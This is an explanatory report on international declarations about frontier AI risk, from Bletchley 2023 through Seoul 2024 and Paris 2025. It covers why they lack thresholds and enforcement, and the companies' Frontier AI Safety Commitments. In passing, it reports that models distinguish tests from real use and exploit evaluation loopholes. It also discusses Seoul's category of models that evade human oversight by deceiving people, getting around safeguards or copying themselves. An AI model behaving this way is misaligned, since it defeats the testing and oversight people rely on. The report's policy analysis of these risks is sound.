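# International declarations on AI risk assessment: what governments pledge, and why thresholds and enforcement are usually missing

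## What a non-binding declaration is and what a pledge to assess risk can contain

International declarations on AI risk are statements by groups of governments that advanced AI could cause serious harm, and that the people who build or oversee it should assess that harm. They mainly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time. Governments adopted the first declaration in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Others followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and again in the autumn of 2026. A declaration is a political statement, so the governments that endorse it take on no duties under international law.

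Risk assessment means judging how likely and how serious the harms from a model are. It relies partly on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Governments have repeatedly agreed that risk assessment must happen, but rarely on which results would require anyone to act.

The gap exists despite widespread attention to AI. The signatories at Bletchley warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and a UN advisory body counted "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" on AI (both quoted in Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Companies and civil society groups take part in much of this work, but Natorski finds that states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the negotiators agree and what happens afterwards. If that is right, anything missing from a declaration is missing largely because governments left it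 out or could not agree on it.

### How a declaration differs from a treaty

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is preparing guidance on non-binding agreements. In June 2026 the chair of its drafting committee presented a provisional definition. It covers written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights or obligations and have no other binding effects under international law (Fife, 2026, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*). To distinguish these texts from treaties, the committee refers to "participants" rather than "parties" and says that states "adopt" the texts rather than "conclude" them. The words "as such" leave room for a non-binding text to influence how lawyers interpret a treaty and to have binding effects under a participant's domestic law.

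A treaty and a non-binding declaration differ in practice when a government breaks its word. Under a treaty, an injured state can bring a legal claim and demand reparation, such as restoring the earlier situation, paying money or apologising. It can also retaliate within legal limits. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains that a non-binding text gives the state none of these legal remedies. The state can still complain that the other government has broken a norm, and it can apply political pressure. The paper treats it as an open empirical question whether the distinction changes behaviour much when no court backs the treaty either. It observes that states frame their agreements with great care, which suggests that they believe the distinction matters.

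Whether a text is legally binding depends on what the governments that made it intended, and they often state this openly. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, the participating governments specified that the UN could not register the text as a treaty. In 1992, governments titled a text on forests a "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles".

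Treaties also take longer. Most need ratification, the formal approval that follows signature and often requires a vote in the legislature, while a declaration usually needs only the governments' agreement. The political scientist Charles Lipson gives examples in an article reprinted in shortened form in *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg, 2007). The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years to complete, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took more than three. American and Soviet negotiators spent seven years on the SALT II arms treaty, and the US Senate then failed to ratify it.

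A declaration is also easier to leave than a treaty. A government can leave a declaration by ceasing to act on it. Many treaties set a notice period for withdrawal, and most arms control agreements let a party withdraw only if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

*Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) explains why a government that wants others to keep their promises might choose an informal agreement over a treaty. No world court can reliably enforce a treaty, so a state that signs one pledges its reputation for keeping its word, and the treaty's formality makes that pledge visible. States choose informal agreements when they want to pledge less, avoid a ratification fight, move fast and quietly, or keep the freedom to revise or drop the bargain. They can settle even important matters this way, as the United States and the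 Soviet Union did when they ended the Cuban missile crisis through an exchange of letters and secret oral promises.

Lipson's argument about uncertainty is the most relevant to AI. Lipson argues that treaties suit arms control because major weapons take years to build and each side can forecast what it will give up by accepting a limit. Negotiators usually confine the treaty to known weapons and give it an expiry date. Oil-exporting countries face a market that moves much faster, so they keep their production quotas informal to be able to adjust them. Frontier AI is closer to the oil case because it changes quickly and unpredictably. Lipson's point about secrecy fits AI declarations badly, since governments publish and publicize them, though it remains unclear how much each government has promised.

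A non-binding declaration gives other states less evidence of how seriously a government takes what it signs than a binding agreement would. It can still be a first step towards one. Abbott and colleagues point out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was aspirational and not very precise, and that a binding covenant later spelled out ideas the declaration had only sketched. They take no position on whether international commitments generally become stronger over time, and they note that some have weakened.

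### Obligation, precision and delegation

"Binding or non-binding" is too coarse a question for comparing these texts. Abbott and colleagues grade commitments on three separate scales. *Obligation* is the degree to which a commitment binds states in law. *Precision* is the degree to which the rules make clear what conduct they require, allow or forbid. *Delegation* is the degree to which states have given third parties authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The scales move independently, as some of the grades that Abbott and colleagues assign show:

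| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Original European Economic Community competition rules | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Low | High | Low |
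| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

High and low are crude grades, and the same article elsewhere calls the Helsinki text only "moderately" precise. Still, the Helsinki row shows that governments can write a non-binding text that is fairly exact about what they will do. Agenda 21, the programme on environment and development that governments adopted in Rio in 1992, is another example. So the non-binding status of AI declarations cannot by itself explain why they lack thresholds. One might even expect governments to accept exact numbers more readily when no court can enforce them.

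The effect of vague language depends on who interprets it. A legislature can forbid reckless driving without defining it, because courts will decide case by case what counts as reckless. The European competition rules in the table worked the same way. The drafters banned agreements that distort competition, and European courts and officials worked out the details over the years. Where no such body exists, the governments that made a vague promise also decide whether they have kept it. The lowest grade of precision on the scale is language so general that nobody can determine whether conduct complies. Abbott and colleagues add that such imprecision is usually deliberate.

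A precise pledge can be less strict than a vague one. Telling a driver who normally goes 50 miles an hour to "drive slowly" may constrain them more than a limit of 55 would. Similarly, a government or company could publish an exact threshold for dangerous AI but set it so high that no model will reach it for years.

### The six parts of a complete pledge

A pledge to assess risk could stop at the word "assess". For the assessment to change what happens to a model, the pledge needs six parts. In an invented pledge about hacking they might look like this:

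1. **Name the risk.** A frontier model could break into hospital computer networks.
2. **Choose the test.** Before release, the developer sets the model to attack ten simulated hospital networks without human help.
3. **Fix the threshold.** The model takes full control of three or more.
4. **State the response.** The developer withholds the model until added safeguards, such as monitoring or restricted access, bring the number below three.
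5. **Check compliance.** A government institute repeats the test and inspects the developer's records.
6. **Impose a consequence.** If the developer releases the model anyway, a regulator takes it off the market.

Naming the risk, choosing the test, fixing the threshold and stating the response are matters of precision. Checking compliance and imposing consequences normally require delegation, because someone other than the developer has to do them. Obligation is separate, because governments could write all six parts into either a treaty or a declaration.

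Choosing a test is difficult. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for such agreements and describes the evaluations that many of them rely on as an immature science. Rewording the instructions can change a model's score considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. If a pledge names only a risk and a threshold, two competent teams could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it crosses the threshold.

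Stating the response raises the question of who carries the burden of proof, on which Scholefield and colleagues compare two positions. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can justify a step such as pausing development, so he wants tests convincing enough to persuade them and the public. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to show that a model is safe, as companies must in other high-risk industries, though they concede that nobody can yet supply the full proof they would like. When the evidence is unclear, which may be most of the time, the model would go ahead under Righetti's assumption but not under Miotti and Wasil's rule. If a pledge doesn't specify a default, whoever is in charge at the time has to choose.

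Developers also have a conflict of interest when they check their own models. They know the models best and may get the fullest performance out of them, but they have reasons not to find problems. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal for private auditors to run routine tests through ordinary access to a model, and for public bodies with security clearance to handle the critical risks, which requires access to the model's inner workings.

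Governments sign international agreements, but companies build most of the models, so someone has to check that each developer follows the rules and that each government applies them. A company that breaks the rules might face a fine or a ban. For governments, one proposal in the review, by Robert Trager and others, would have an international body certify states that meet common standards. Certified states would then have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

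A pledge can have some effect without formal penalties. Abbott and colleagues observe that when international organisations monitor states and publish what they find, bad conduct has consequences for states that want others to trust them. Publicity is much less effective when a pledge sets no threshold. A government that has promised only to test can publish an alarming score, do nothing more and still have kept its promise.

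### Computing-power, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold is a level, set in advance, at which a defined response is required. In Seoul in May 2024, governments promised to work towards thresholds for severe AI risks. They could base these thresholds on computing power, capability or estimated risk.

A threshold can be set in computing power, as in this invented rule: "Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations must notify its government and run the agreed tests before release." A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion. Such a threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins. Large training runs are also easier to detect because the chips are physical goods that come from a few suppliers. Models trained with more computing power have also tended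 to be more capable.

That tendency is an observed pattern rather than a law of nature, so a computing-power threshold works best as a first filter to select models for closer study. The threshold also becomes outdated, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Miotti and Wasil want states to review the number at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest every couple of months. Even people who favour strict controls disagree about the level at which international controls should begin. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues collected range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousand-fold difference.

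**Capability.** The rule about taking over three of ten simulated hospital networks is a capability threshold. It is more closely tied to the harm than a count of arithmetic operations is, but it depends on the test. Righetti points out that a model that cannot do a dangerous task under test is probably safe in that respect, provided the testers really tried to bring the ability out, but a model that can do it is not necessarily dangerous. Real hospitals have defenders, and a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti proposes working backwards from evidence that would settle the matter, for example a controlled trial of whether non-experts could build a bioweapon with a model's help. Such trials would probably be slow and expensive.

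A hypothetical risk threshold might read: "A developer may not release a model that adds more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills over a thousand people." This kind of threshold comes closest to what the public cares about, but it is the hardest to measure, because the risk depends partly on how many groups attempt an attack, which no test of the model can show. Suppose twenty groups try each year, and the model raises each group's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million. The added risk is then about 20 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 50,000, and the developer may not release the model. If an analyst believes that only five groups are trying, the added risk is 1 in 200,000 and the developer may release it.

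Some authors therefore state the risk threshold in words rather than numbers. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others propose that only a joint international laboratory should develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and that nobody should develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls exist. Like the ban on reckless driving, this can work if some body has the authority to decide what "tolerable" means. If a declaration creates no such body, each government would decide for itself.

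### How to read the verbs

Much of the difference between one declaration and the next lies in the verbs. Here is one invented sentence in four versions:

- "We **recognise** the importance of testing frontier models before release."
- "We **plan to** test frontier models before release."
- "We **commit to** testing frontier models before release."
- "Each Party **shall** test frontier models before release."

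A government that "recognises" something is stating an opinion, which no later conduct could breach. "Plan to" describes an intention, so a government that changes its plan should explain why, but it has not broken a promise. "Commit to" is a promise, and other governments can fairly complain if it is broken, though in a declaration their complaint is political rather than legal. "Shall", used with "Party", is treaty language and normally signals a legal duty.

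The strength of a text's verbs does not always match its legal force. Abbott and colleagues cite binding treaties with very soft wording: members of the International Monetary Fund undertake only to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies, with due regard to their circumstances, and parties to the covenant on economic and social rights undertake "to take steps" towards those rights. Conversely, the UN General Assembly often adopts declarations in unconditional language, although it has no general power to make law.

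What a government promises to do matters as well as the verb it uses. "Commits to continue discussing" tests is a very small promise despite its strong verb, and phrases such as "as appropriate" or "in line with national circumstances" leave most of the decision to the government that made the pledge. Suppose one group of states agrees in a treaty that "each Party shall ensure adequate testing of frontier models", and another group declares that "we plan to test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to publish the results within thirty days of its release". The treaty has the stronger verb and is legally binding, but outsiders could tell whether a government had done what it said only under the declaration, because it sets a deadline for publishing results.

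## Bletchley 2023 and Seoul 2024: governments list the risks and promise thresholds

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, the first day of a summit the British government called. The United States and China both signed, as did Brazil, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has the full text and the list of signatories.

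### What the Bletchley signatories agreed

The signatories thought frontier models could do great harm if people misused them deliberately or if developers lost control of systems that do not follow human intent. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also that frontier systems might amplify disinformation. They were worried partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict.

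The governments' definition of the frontier covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", but they did not specify whether "today" means November 2023 or the current date. If it means November 2023, the category now includes a great many ordinary products, and if it means the current date, a model can leave the frontier without becoming any less dangerous. The ambiguity mattered little at the time because nothing in the text depended on whether a given model was covered.

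The signatories set an agenda of identifying shared risks, building a common body of evidence about them, and "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". "Respective" meant that each government would make its own policy, and the others would collaborate "as appropriate while recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances". The governments also agreed that a proportionate approach "could include" sorting AI risks into categories, again "where appropriate" and according to national circumstances. This is the closest the declaration comes to a threshold, because categories need boundaries, but any country could decline to draw them.

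Set against the six parts of a complete pledge, the text looks like this:

| Part of the pledge | What the signatories agreed | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Name the risk | Misuse and loss of control, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Settled in broad terms |
| Choose the test | Developers have a strong responsibility to test; countries will work on "appropriate evaluation metrics" | Developers and each state |
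| Fix the threshold | Countries may classify risks | Each state |
| State the response | Countries will "as appropriate act" | Each state |
| Check compliance | Encouragement to developers to be open about their plans | Developers |
| Impose a consequence | Nothing | Each state, under its own law |

The passage on developers uses some of the weakest language in the document. Governments "encourage all relevant actors" to provide "context-appropriate" transparency about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Because this is only encouragement, a company that published nothing would not have broken a commitment.

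The "respective" clause can reasonably be defended, because the governments had very different approaches to AI at home. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, the United States had a new executive order and a set of voluntary company pledges, China had its own governance framework, and Britain was still preparing its response to a consultation. Several governments would probably have refused to sign a text that set one policy for all of them. The clause let them sign the same description of the danger, including the possibility of "catastrophic" harm, without first agreeing how to regulate it.

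Some participants at the summit wanted more, and thresholds were under discussion from the start. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists "more ambitious policies" that participants discussed and left for later meetings. One was that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until someone had shown it to be safe. They could apply this rule to models that reached certain capability thresholds, creating "gates" that a model had to pass before deployment. This proposal includes both a threshold and a response, and it assigns the burden of proof as Miotti and Wasil favour. Another idea was for governments to set standards for how often a model may fail or surprise its users, measured in a way that others could reproduce. Several participants also expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal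 or regulatory footing. The summary does not attribute any of these ideas to a particular country, so it is unclear how much support each had among governments.

On 2 November a smaller group of countries and leading companies accepted a plan for state-led tests of the next generation of models before release. Countries committed, "depending on their circumstances", to develop public testing capacity, and the companies agreed to support "appropriate" independent evaluation of their next models. They did not agree on what would happen to a model that did badly. A week later *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (Scully, 2023), a statement to the British Parliament, listed among the results a joint agreement that frontier models would be tested "both before and after they are rolled out". The statement repeated the qualifications further down, but anyone who read only the headline items would have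 thought that testing was now required.

### The International AI Safety Report

The agenda item on shared evidence produced the most lasting result of the Bletchley summit. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead a review of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The review is now called the International AI Safety Report.

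The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for producing the report, which date from February 2024. Each government represented at Bletchley, and the UN, could nominate a member to an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the chair has the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording, so no government can veto a finding. Panel members who still disagree with a passage near the end of the process can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The rules also bar the writers from making policy recommendations.

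The declaration was non-binding, but the writers delivered roughly on schedule. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full report followed on 29 January 2025, a few weeks later than planned, and its writers presented it in Paris the next month. According to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), about 100 experts worked on the report, and Britain agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries found a permanent home for it. Two shorter updates came out later in 2025, and a second full edition followed in February 2026.

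In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Several of their findings bear directly on thresholds:

- Testing before release has become harder to rely on. Models more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.
- In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.
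- Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

The second finding is an example of an inconclusive result, since the tests did not establish whether the models were dangerous or safe. The companies chose their own response, which seems to have been cautious, but no government had specified in advance what should follow an inconclusive result.

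In a foreword to the same edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, fairly describes the world's risk management frameworks as "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". His government had signed both the Bletchley text and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The edition itself could describe dangerous-capability thresholds as a practice and set out the evidence for and against them, but it could not propose one.

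Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for proof, they may leave society exposed. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa, has since reached much the same view in a preliminary report released on 1 July 2026, whose wider scope includes the economy, human rights and child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that conclusive evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. One way out is for governments to agree on a threshold before the evidence arrives, so that they can act quickly when it does. Neither scientific body has the job of setting one. The safety report's rules forbid it to recommend policy, and the UN panel offers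 governments a shared evidence base.

Experts noticed this gap early. In November 2024, Bengio presented a draft to an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD (2025) records that members wanted better ways to bring such findings into policy and discussed keeping reports on the science separate from reports on what governments should do about it. The summits set up the scientific report but never commissioned one on policy.

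Support for the scientific report has also shifted. Twenty-nine countries, including China but not the United States, nominated panel members for the 2026 edition.

### Two groups of signatories at Seoul

The next summit, co-hosted by South Korea and Britain on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced three government texts. People often call all three "the Seoul Declaration", but only one contains the threshold promise. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three.

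Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration on the first day. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In it, they describe safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, support the creation of government AI safety institutes, and "note" pledges that sixteen companies made the same day. The Declaration does not mention thresholds. The leaders annexed a Statement of Intent on safety science, expressing a "shared ambition to develop an international network", which led to the Network of testing institutes that November. They also intended to share information about models and create evaluations together, but qualified both with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

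Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement on the second day. The list of signatories is close to Bletchley's, but it omits Brazil, China and Ireland and adds Mexico and New Zealand. Chinese officials took part in that day's safety discussions in Seoul, according to the UK Government's press release of 22 May, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China did not sign the statement, and the press release gives no reason. Any thresholds that grew out of the statement would therefore have begun without China, which ranks second in AI.

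### The wording on severe risks

The Ministerial Statement is much more specific than anything from Bletchley. The relevant passages are paragraphs 1.2 to 1.4 and paragraph W3, near the end.

In paragraph 1.2 the ministers describe three roles for governments but don't commit to any action by a certain date. First, they "recognize our role to establish frameworks" for managing the risks of frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available". That phrase excludes models that a company uses only internally, however capable they are. Second, they recognise an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models that companies develop in their own countries and that could pose severe risks. Promoting evaluations is weaker than requiring them, and a government with no frontier developer on its territory would have very little to do. Third, they "acknowledge our role"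 in identifying thresholds, together with companies, civil society, academics and the international community.

The same paragraph lists criteria for judging risk. An assessment "may include" a model's capabilities, limitations and propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do), the safeguards and how well they resist attack, the foreseeable uses and misuses, the setting in which people use the model, and how many people it reaches. The list is sensible, and broader than a list of dangerous capabilities would be, but the criteria have no weights. Two assessors could therefore follow paragraph 1.2 faithfully and still disagree about a model with strong knowledge of chemistry, good refusal training and 200 million users. One might call the risk severe because of the knowledge and the number of users, while the other might call it acceptable because of the refusal training.

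Paragraph 1.3 lists the first family of severe risks, chemical and biological weapons. A model could pose such a risk if it can "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using these weapons or the means to deliver them. This is hard to test mainly because of the word "meaningfully", since search engines and textbooks also assist people. A tester would have to choose a comparison (such as a novice with internet access), a task and an amount of improvement, and the ministers specified none of these. They also limited the risk to non-state actors, so help to a government's secret weapons programme is not covered.

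The other family of risks, in paragraph 1.4, involves a model that might "evade human oversight". The ministers' examples are getting around safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, and copying or adapting itself without explicit human approval. Here they wrote "capability or propensity", whereas the weapons paragraph has only "capability". The difference makes sense because a weapons risk arises when a person asks for help, while a model evades oversight through its own behaviour. An evaluator can test capability by setting a task and seeing whether the model succeeds. Propensity is harder to test because what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave depends heavily on the situation, and the model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

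Neither paragraph mentions cyberattacks, although cybersecurity was one of the two fields that had especially concerned the Bletchley signatories six months earlier. Nuclear and radiological weapons are also missing. The ministers wrote that severe risks "could be posed" by the capabilities they listed, so the list may not be complete, but it gives governments no starting point for setting a threshold for hacking.

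### The threshold promise

In paragraph W3, the ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which the level of risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". They also plan to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. Their ambition is to develop proposals "for consideration" before the AI Action Summit in Paris, then less than nine months away.

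The governments said only that they "plan" to act, and the timetable was weaker still. They would consider proposals before Paris if somebody developed them, which was itself only an ambition. The ministers named no government or institute to draft them and did not provide for a progress report. If no proposals arrived by February 2025, it would be hard to point to any one country that had failed.

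The phrase "absent appropriate mitigations" means that a Seoul threshold marks the point at which safeguards become necessary, not a point beyond which nobody may build or sell the model. Suppose an evaluation finds that a model with its safeguards removed gives novices substantial help with a weapon, but that the safeguards block nearly all such requests. The model has crossed the threshold, because the risk would be severe without mitigations, but its developer could still release it if the safeguards count as "appropriate". W3 does not specify who judges whether the safeguards are adequate, which is the most important decision in a case like this.

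The agreement was a plan to identify thresholds, with an ambition to develop proposals, but British officials described it in firmer terms. The UK Government's press release described the countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds" and quoted the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, as saying "we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The next day a minister went further, telling the House of Commons that countries had "agreed to set thresholds", according to the record in Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit*.

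The press release also contains the more accurate version. Its opening line refers to "developing proposals", and a later paragraph mentions the ambition to discuss them before Paris. But the stronger version spread more widely. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that more than two dozen countries had committed to developing shared thresholds, under a headline about "red lines". That summer, the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* described 27 countries and 16 companies as having "committed to setting risk thresholds".

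"Red lines" was the least accurate description of the Seoul wording, which avoids calling any capability unacceptable regardless of the safeguards a developer adds. Researchers usually reserve the term for such capabilities.

### What outsiders proposed for Paris

The OECD made the first serious attempt after Seoul to gather input on thresholds, through a public consultation. It asked which kinds would be useful, how to measure real systems against them and what to require of a system that exceeded one. It also acknowledged the main objections in advance. Some critics found existing thresholds based on computing power "somewhat arbitrary" and feared unintended consequences, and others pointed out that nobody can enforce a company's voluntary threshold.

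Alongside it, Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed experts in September and October 2024 (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). They invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and the 166 who took part rated their agreement with 98 statements.

The participants agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different thresholds should serve different purposes, such as deciding when a model needs closer study or when its developer should pause. They also agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that government authorities should be able to enforce them, and that computing power alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable. Most participants thought that a company whose model crosses a threshold should disclose this publicly and inform the key stakeholders.

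The experts agreed on disclosure, but not on what else a company should do after crossing a threshold, how to justify a particular level, or how many levels there should be. These questions concern the threshold and response parts of a pledge. Since 166 specialists with no national interests to defend could not settle them in an anonymous questionnaire, 27 governments were unlikely to do so quickly.

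On the other hand, Schuett and colleagues point out that their survey may have suggested that thresholds are desirable, because it asked many questions about how to set them but never asked directly whether they are appropriate at all. Some participants raised doubts anyway, as did members of the OECD's expert group when they heard the preliminary results in November 2024. These members suggested that a threshold makes sense where risk rises steeply above some value, as with speed limits, but may not make sense elsewhere. Some of them also wanted to separate the question of how large a risk is, which evidence can help answer, from the question of how much risk to accept, which is a value judgment.

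The most concrete draft came from *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, which Eva Behrens and Bengüsu Özcan wrote for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank. They asked governments to adopt interim thresholds in Paris and improve them over time. The thresholds were qualitative descriptions of three capabilities: helping with biological synthesis, self-replication, and a model's ability to alter and improve its own code. Experts would turn these descriptions into numbers where they could. Behrens and Özcan combined the capabilities with a ceiling on the computing power used in training. They did not choose the ceiling, but pointed to the 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act and the 10^26 in a US executive order as precedents.

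Behrens and Özcan argue that imperfect thresholds protect the public better than none while the science matures. They note that regulators in radiology and food safety also rely on expert consensus where experimental data are scarce. Their plan goes further than the Seoul text by having every participating country create a national regulator by the end of 2025 to implement international guidelines and oversee compliance, much as national nuclear regulators do. A country could also accept another's finding that a model is low-risk, so developers would not have to repeat procedures in every market.

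Like "meaningfully assist", the draft's phrase "ability to facilitate bio-synthesis" does not specify how much help a model must be able to give to qualify. The proposal also did not specify what a developer must do once a model qualifies, beyond treating it as posing particularly significant risks. Even so, it would have given governments a text to amend or reject, which W3 had not.

In January 2025 Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, listed the earlier promises on which Paris should report progress: the companies' safety frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and the Network of institutes. They did not include the governments' own promise on thresholds. They argued that keeping existing commitments might matter more than strengthening them, because demanding too much too fast could drive governments away just as a new US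 administration took office. That is a serious argument, but the threshold plan was itself an existing commitment of sorts, and it was already being overlooked a month before it was due.

### What became of the promise

No government appears to have publicly proposed thresholds before the Paris summit. Officials may have exchanged drafts privately, but none has become public. The statement governments issued in Paris in February 2025 contained no thresholds.

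Thresholds were still under discussion by the time of the Paris summit. On 7 February, a few days before the main summit, the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) held a two-hour session on them at a conference outside the city. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, the programme for the session, cites the Seoul "ambition to identify thresholds" as background, a more careful reading than the OECD had given the previous summer. The speakers came from the EU's AI Office, the British institute, Google DeepMind, Meta and several research and industry bodies, along with specialists in nuclear safety and aerospace.

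Participants disagreed about the comparison with older industries. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the session, cites the American rule that an aircraft failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Some participants doubted that anyone could produce such a figure for AI, because the systems keep changing, there are few past incidents to count, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in too many different ways. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Both points seem right. The nuclear example shows that an industry can start before it has much data, but it doesn't show how to estimate the risk of a model whose uses nobody can list.

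Participants also observed that companies' own frameworks had begun to cover similar dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. By then, the companies had named a wider range of risks than government ministers had in Seoul. Participants warned against letting the convergence turn into groupthink.

The organisers ended with open questions, including "What actions should be taken if thresholds are crossed?" Governments had planned to have proposals ready by this point, but the government institute that had done most to continue the work on thresholds was still asking for ideas about how to respond. The full survey results were not published until August 2025, six months after the summit they might have informed.

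A later exchange in the British Parliament suggests that little had changed at home. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government had defined a threshold of dangerous capability that would trigger government action. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that four other departments manage the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "including defining thresholds for harm", and that the technology department does not set thresholds in other departments' areas. Narayan did not confirm or deny that any threshold exists. There may be good security reasons for keeping one secret, but a secret threshold could not serve the purpose of W3, because developers and other governments would not know where it was.

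Three weeks later, a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute tests frontier models "against clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception", according to Westminster Brief. The two answers may be compatible, since the departments that deal with weapons are not obviously responsible for AI that evades human oversight. But self-replication and deception were already on the ministers' list in Seoul. To turn either into a red line, the government would have to specify a test and how much of the behaviour in that test is too much.

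## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments: companies set the thresholds themselves

Ministers in Seoul planned to look for thresholds together, while AI companies promised to set their own. On 21 May 2024, the first day of the summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge on how to develop and release frontier models. The signatories listed by Infosecurity Magazine include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. The latest signatories were added to the UK government's web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

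### What the companies promised

The pledge consists of eight commitments. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, quote the ones that matter most for thresholds:

- The companies will assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle". They will always do so before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate".
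- They will set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".
- They will establish "explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model reaches a threshold.
- If no safeguards can bring a model's risks back under the thresholds, they promise "not to develop or deploy" it at all.

No government text of the time contained a promise like the last one. The companies said they would stop if safeguards proved inadequate, a case the ministers had left open. Their promise also covers development, so unlike the ministers' text, it applies to models that a company uses only internally.

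The companies therefore covered more of the six parts of a complete pledge than the governments did. They promised to set a threshold, state a response, and explain in published safety frameworks how they would measure the risks. They also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, which gives outsiders something to check, but nobody imposes a consequence on a company that breaks its commitments.

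The weakness of the commitments is that each company sets its own thresholds. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish the thresholds at which risks would be "deemed by it to be 'intolerable'". Suppose two companies build nearly identical models that can help a novice with two of the five steps in making a pathogen. The first company deems the risk intolerable if a model gets the novice past any single step they could not manage alone, and the second only if it can take the novice through the whole process. The first company has to add safeguards or stop, while the second can release its model as it is, and both have kept the promise they made in Seoul.

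The company also judges whether its mitigations are adequate, so it can go ahead after crossing its own threshold once it decides that its safeguards work.

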